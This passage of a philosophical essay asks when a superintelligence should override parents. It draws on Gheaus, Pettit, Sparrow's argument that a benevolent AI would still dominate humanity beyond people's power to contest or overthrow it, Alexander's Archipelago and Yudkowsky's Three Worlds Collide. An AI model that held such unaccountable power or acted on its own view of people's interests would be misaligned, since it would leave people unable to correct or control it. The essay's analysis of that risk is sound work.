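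Clayton compares parents with voters, who have some power over their fellow citizens even when they vote badly. Gheaus replies that voters can't govern themselves without affecting each other, whereas an adult can run her own life without controlling a child's. That is true of one adult, but a generation that let a superintelligence raise its children would also let it decide what the next generation of citizens valued, and those citizens would be the people meant to judge how it was using its power.

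This argument does not depend on how much Ana enjoys being a mother, and children also benefit from what it protects, since they will live in that society as adults. It supports human parents against the superintelligence but does little for Ana and Paul against the couple across town, who are also human. The case for preferring Ana and Paul to that couple has to rest on the parents' own interests or Leo's tie to his mother. The argument is still a reason not to let the superintelligence choose Leo's parents, because an authority that chose every child's parents would have nearly as much influence as one that raised the children.

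### Kind owners

Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that a superintelligence can substantially reduce people's freedom even if it rarely intervenes, so weighing the harm of each intervention would understate the damage. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that one party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make, whether or not it actually interferes. As Sparrow writes, "The pets of kind owners are still pets." Power is arbitrary in this sense when nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people it affects, as they themselves see them.

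Ana and Paul would be raising Leo only with the superintelligence's permission. It might never comment on his bedtime, but they would know that it could take over whenever it liked. Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to pander to a superintelligence as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them. Ana might start putting Leo to bed early in case the superintelligence disapproved of a later bedtime.

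One reply is that the superintelligence could consult people and do only what they decided. Sparrow answers that people must also be able to stop a power that fails to convince them, and in the last resort to overthrow it, which they could not do with a superintelligence. Another reply is to build it so that it never wants to overstep. He thinks a guarantee about its wishes would still leave people at its mercy, and that freedom would require it to be unable to act against them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent would also risk making permanent a mistaken idea of people's interests.

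If Pettit's definition is right, Sparrow's conclusion is hard to avoid. It gives less guidance on when to override parents, because domination comes from having power, whether or not it is used. Ana is equally free, in this sense, whether the superintelligence saves the diabetic child next door or leaves her to die. Sparrow concludes that people should reconsider whether AI research is wise. That is consistent with the argument, but it doesn't settle what a superintelligence that already exists should do about Leo.

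Parents have unaccountable power too. Gheaus thinks their discretion to keep other people out of a child's life is dominating wherever it goes further than the child's interests require. A two-year-old can't contest her parents' decisions. A superintelligence that checked her parents' power would protect her from it, but would also put the whole family under a greater power.

Pettit holds that power is not arbitrary if the people under it can effectively contest its decisions. A superintelligence could give Ana its reasons and let a human court reverse its decision. She would then be much better off than a parent who never learns that anyone has made a decision. But the court's rulings would take effect only if the superintelligence chose to obey them.

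## Two imagined authorities over parents: Archipelago and Three Worlds Collide

No authority has ever had unlimited power over every family, so there are no real cases to study, but two writers have imagined such an authority and worked out what it might do about other people's children. *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes a government strong enough to destroy any city that disobeys it. In *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a science-fiction novella by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, humans meet aliens too powerful to fight.

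*Archipelago* and *Three Worlds Collide* are thought experiments with invented facts, so neither is evidence of what a superintelligence would do. Each starts from a narrow ground for overriding parents and reasons from there, and a reader can check whether the later steps follow. Yudkowsky thinks stories can do more than this. In *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* he argues that *Uncle Tom's Cabin* was a valid argument against slavery because it made readers feel what slaves suffered. Alexander, commenting as Yvain, replied that a novel about a girl who dies in a sweatshop would be just as moving a case for banning sweatshops, although that question is far more complicated. He seems right, especially about stories whose author has invented the world as well as the characters.

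### Islands with their own rules

Alexander starts from the liberal rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. He thinks that if harm means only violence and theft, the rule ignores real damage, such as what tobacco advertising does to people who take up smoking. If harm includes indirect damage, everyone can use the rule to control everyone else. In one of his examples, somebody wants to ban private schools because religious ones might teach children to hate gay people.

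To get away from such arguments, he imagines that a wizard reveals an unsettled archipelago and gives a free ship to any group that wants to start a colony. Conservative Christians start one that bans sexual deviancy, and people who want to lose weight start one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts at work. Each colony writes a charter and admits people who agree with it. Adults who dislike the rules can go elsewhere, so nobody has to decide which way of life is best.

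A central government, UniGov, stops the communities from invading or polluting one another. It also protects them from unwanted ideas. A community can keep out television, for example, and nobody may force it to have more contact with outsiders than it wants.

### How UniGov's role grows

Children never agreed to their community's charter. Alexander imagines Christian settlers whose daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. He writes that the "absolute minimum" is that she can walk into a UniGov embassy, ask to leave and fly for free to a community that suits her. UniGov would burn down the city if anyone used the slightest coercion to keep her.

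Alexander recognizes that this is not enough. An abused child may be too young to know that she can leave, or adults may have convinced her that she is evil or that leaving would betray her family. UniGov therefore enforces "some pretty strict laws on child-rearing", which he doesn't specify. Its representatives also teach a mandatory class where every child learns about the other communities, gets a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world" and finds out where to ask for a ticket. The list of communities always begins with the capital, which must admit anyone and which UniGov runs as an inoffensive home for people with nowhere particular to go.

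Alexander says that UniGov does very little beyond its work with children and some evening out of taxes, but the work with children is a large exception. The compulsory class overrides a community's right to refuse outside ideas, and it applies to every child, including those nobody has mistreated. The child-rearing laws bring back the argument about harm that he designed the islands to avoid, because someone has to decide what counts as bad child-rearing.

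The philosopher Robert Nozick had already faced the same problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The last part of the book describes a "framework" in which people found whatever communities they like, however restrictive, while a minimal state protects their rights, including the right to leave. Nozick wrote that children present harder problems than adults, and that some way must exist to ensure that they are "informed of the range of alternatives in the world". But he noted that their home community might think it important for them not to hear of a sexually free community a hundred miles away. He left this conflict unresolved, as an example of how much work remained on the details.

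Even this was a large concession for Nozick, because he thought the state should do little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud and enforce contracts. Someone has to pay for informing the children and override parents who object.

### What a right to leave requires

One way to test UniGov's powers is to ask whether a child could use her right to leave without them. The ticket and the ban on coercion make up the right itself. She also needs some information, since she can't choose another community if she has never heard of any. But she only needs to know that other communities exist, that she may go and where to ask, which an official could explain in an afternoon.

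The capital is necessary as well, because Alexander lets the other communities turn immigrants away, and without it a child could have a ticket and nowhere to go. The capital doesn't have to be neutral, but if it is, fewer parents will have reason to see the ticket as an attempt to convert their children.

The "non-brainwashed view of the world" is harder to justify. Children taught that everyone outside their community is a murderer can't make real use of the ticket until someone corrects this. But if they are taught that everyone outside will go to hell, the government would be teaching theology by correcting them. UniGov would have to separate false beliefs that trap children from religious beliefs that merely make them reluctant to go, and a belief in hell may keep a child from leaving just as effectively as a false belief about murderers.

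The right to leave justifies basic medical care and roughly the schooling that the modest version of an open future requires, because a child who dies for lack of insulin cannot leave, and one who can't read will struggle to live anywhere else. It doesn't justify much of the rest of child protection. Suppose parents in the Twelve Tribes cane a girl for nine years, and at fourteen she walks out healthy and able to look after herself. She has used her right to leave, but the nine years of caning still matter. UniGov can forbid the caning only on the ground that it harms her, so it needs a harm threshold as well as a right to leave.

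Alexander also sets no minimum age for the ticket. If UniGov honours every request, Nina can leave at seven after a quarrel about her bedtime. If it honours only serious requests, an official has to judge each child's maturity, as English and Irish judges do when a teenager refuses treatment. UniGov also has to choose someone to look after a ten-year-old who reaches the capital, so a young child who leaves passes from her parents' authority to the government's. UniGov is then in much the same position as the Norwegian officials who placed a Muslim boy in a Christian home.

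UniGov's power to tax people who move makes leaving a community harder. Alexander worries about families who use a community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for other people's children. UniGov would charge them higher taxes, and it might keep the money itself so that a lesbian doesn't have to support the town that oppressed her. The tax seems fair for parents who planned the move, but a young woman who grew up in the town never chose its schools and would still be taxed for leaving.

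### Objections to relying on exit

Alexander himself has doubts. He notes that Americans can already move among fifty states or go abroad, yet few do so for political reasons because property, friends, family and jobs keep them where they are. He calls the Archipelago a pure case to compare reality with, not a practical solution. His doubts apply even more strongly to children, because the daughter who flies out loses her parents, brothers and sisters on the same day. If few children asked for tickets, that would not show that the rest were content.

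The political theorist Susan Moller Okin made a related argument in 2002. She pointed out that girls in many traditional groups get less schooling than boys, marry earlier and learn to think less of themselves. The people with the most reason to leave are therefore often the least able to, and many would find losing their community unthinkable.

Chandran Kukathas, another political theorist, draws the opposite conclusion from a similar picture in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He would leave communities alone as long as members are free to go, even if leaving is very hard for them. In an earlier essay he accepted that this kind of toleration would protect some communities that raise children illiterate or deny them conventional medical care. His version shows that the authority can keep a small role if it doesn't help children use their right to leave. Few people would accept those harms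 to children, and Alexander plainly doesn't.

Another critic asked who would teach UniGov's class, who would decide what it contains and what would keep the government in check, since the islanders pay it taxes but have no say in it. Alexander's only answer is that in his fantasy the islanders are all proud of UniGov because it protects their differences. The critic also thought the design too remote from the real world to teach anything. That seems too harsh, since every model leaves things out, but the question about the class is a good one. Parents in Maryland went to the Supreme Court over a few storybooks in one school district, and a superintelligence that taught the class would be teaching every child in the world.

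### Parents who eat their children

In Yudkowsky's story, a human research ship meets an alien ship near a star that has just flared up. The aliens send over their archives, from which the humans learn that each parent has about a hundred children and that the adults eat nearly all of them. The children are about as mature as human preteens. They can talk, and they run away and protest. A swallowed child's brain survives for about a month, probably in great pain.

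The humans call these aliens Babyeaters. The adults love their children and regard eating them as a noble sacrifice, and their word for "good" means "to eat children". The custom began as a way to prevent starvation. Technology now lets them have fewer children instead, but they choose not to.

When a crew member starts to say that one can't impose human standards on aliens, a colleague slaps him. The ship's commander, Akon, later explains that the humans wish to respect the Babyeaters' choices, but the children don't share those choices and are unwilling victims. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned in much the same way in its remark about martyrs in *Prince*.

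The harm here would meet any threshold, but the crew can't find an acceptable remedy. They could exterminate the adults, imprison them forever or alter the species so that each couple had only one child. The ship's expert on aliens says that Babyeaters who could not eat their young would see themselves as horrors, and that it would be kinder to kill them.

### Parents who let their children feel pain

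Then a third ship arrives. Its crew belong to a species that communicates through sex, feels the suffering of others as its own, and thinks many times faster than humans. They have abolished pain, embarrassment and romantic misery among themselves, and they call themselves, in translation, the Super Happy People. They are distressed to learn that humans, though also advanced, still allow suffering.

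Akon tells the Superhappies that humans have chosen to live this way, and their spokeswoman replies that human children have not. Adults may have theories about the value of pain, she says, but a child who is hurt only wants it to stop. Akon has just used the same argument against the Babyeaters. In both cases, adults value something that hurts their children, the children don't, and a stronger species concludes that the adults' opinion can't settle the matter. Akon later thinks of a ten-year-old screaming with a broken finger, and wonders why human doctors only partly numb it.

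A harm threshold set between a broken finger and a month of dying in a parent's stomach would let humans rescue the Babyeater children and keep the Superhappies out of human homes. But the Superhappies have no reason to set it there. They have lived without pain, and they regard a child's broken finger as a serious and easily preventable harm, much as a modern doctor regards untreated diabetes. In the threshold model, they would put a high value on *b*, the gain from acting, where human parents would put a low one.

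Human parents could also say that a child's protest proves little by itself, because children protest against vaccinations and bedtimes too. Parents ignore these protests because they expect the child to agree with them later. This argument distinguishes human parents from the Babyeaters, whose victims never live to agree or disagree. It is a weaker defense against the Superhappies. Most human adults accept that some pain was part of growing up, but they grew up among people who thought so. As with the Amish children, the upbringing in dispute helped to form the later opinion.

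### The Superhappies' bargain

The Superhappies do not simply give orders. They propose that each species adopt some of the others' values, so that all three give something up:

- The Babyeaters would go on eating their young, but only before the young became conscious. The victims could still flee and object by instinct.
- Humans and Superhappies would compensate the Babyeaters by having many more infants and eating most of them, also before consciousness.
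- Humans and Babyeaters would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles.
- The Superhappies would acquire a sense of humour, learn to enjoy more complex pleasures and make art that humans like.

Akon believes the Superhappies would have offered the same terms if they had been the weaker side. But the Superhappies expect a refusal from the Babyeaters and intend to use force. When negotiations fail, the Superhappies destroy the Babyeater ship.

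The bargain goes far beyond the complaint about children, because it would also alter every adult and have humans eat infants. A reader of the story suggested a narrower remedy, in which humans would grow up with pain switched off and later decide whether to switch it on. That would fully answer the argument that children have not chosen pain, and it would satisfy Diekema's condition that the state use the least intrusive option.

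The Superhappies don't offer this, because the pain of human adults distresses them too. Akon finds their argument about children the hardest to answer, but it applies to only part of what they want to do. A real authority could misuse the argument in the same way, by citing children's interests to justify measures that served its own.

### Two endings

The story has two endings. In the one Yudkowsky calls the "Normal Ending", Akon accepts the bargain. A quarter of his crew kill themselves. On Earth, many parents kill their children and themselves before the Superhappies arrive to change them. Akon boards an alien ship in tears and, in the closing line, lives happily ever after.

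In the "True Ending", the officer responsible for the crew's sanity stuns Akon and takes command. The ship returns to Huygens, a colony the aliens would have to pass through to reach the rest of humanity, and the crew makes its star explode. Fifteen billion people live there, and they have under four hours' warning, too little time to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children. The explosion cuts off the aliens' route, so humans elsewhere stay as they are.

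The humans give in to the Superhappies in one ending and escape them in the other, but neither ending refutes the Superhappies' argument. The crew had earlier thought of blowing up the star where the three ships met, but recoiled because this would also have cut the Superhappies off from the Babyeaters, whose children would have gone on dying. By destroying Huygens instead, they leave the Superhappies free to override Babyeater parents but unable to reach human ones. One can defend this difference by pointing out that the Babyeaters do much greater harm, but the characters don't. In both endings, the human children who die are killed by humans, which is also awkward for the human side.

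### What readers made of it

Many readers preferred surrender. One commenter on *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* had never needed stitches or had a broken heart, and didn't feel that anything was missing. Another asked whether a life without suffering, in which people ate infants who were not conscious, was bad enough to justify killing fifteen billion people. An essay on the wiki All The Tropes argues that the usual objections to a life of pleasure, that people would stop making friends, creating things and learning about the world, don't apply because the Superhappies do all three.

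The reader who asked about the fifteen billion also gave the best argument on the other side. The reader argued that nobody could remove pain from a human brain without changing anything else, so the result would not be human at all. Whether pain can be removed that way is a factual question about brains, and the Superhappies would know more about it than the reader does. If they could do it, the objection would lose most of its force.

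Other readers criticised the Superhappies' methods. In a discussion of *Normal Ending*, one wrote that having no acceptable choice drives people to desperate acts such as suicide, and that a species devoted to happiness should have known this. Another replied that the Superhappies were not good at predicting humans. Real parents also react to compulsion, as Daniel Hauser's mother did when she fled with him. An authority that counted only the pain it removed would overlook these reactions.

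A reader discussing the chapter *Three Worlds Decide* thought the Superhappies should first have shared with humans their ability to feel what others feel. Parents who felt their children's pain might have changed their minds without any threat. This is more respectful than force, but it isn't persuasion, because the parents would be judging with minds the Superhappies had already altered.

These reactions are weak evidence of which side is right. Yudkowsky's essay *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* includes the economist Robin Hanson's warning that people's moral beliefs depend on which dilemmas they consider and in what order, and that a story's author chooses both. One reader complained that the surrender ending was short and gloomy, while the other ending had all the excitement.

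### Why the two lines widen

UniGov starts by offering a ticket out and ends up with a school and a family code because a child can't use a right to leave on her own. She needs to know about it, reach an embassy safely and have someone to look after her when she arrives. These needs also set some limit on UniGov. Once a girl can read, knows where to ask and has a home to go to, her right to leave gives the government no reason to teach her anything more. A parent could make this objection, and UniGov could recognise it under its own rule.

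The Superhappies always intervene when a child is in pain and wants it to stop, whether the child is human or Babyeater. This rule affects every human family because the Superhappies count as harm some things that humans consider part of an ordinary childhood. More knowledge would not narrow the rule, since they may understand better than a child's parents how much a broken finger hurts. Akon can tell them only that humans judge pain differently, and they reply that this matters less to them than it does to him.
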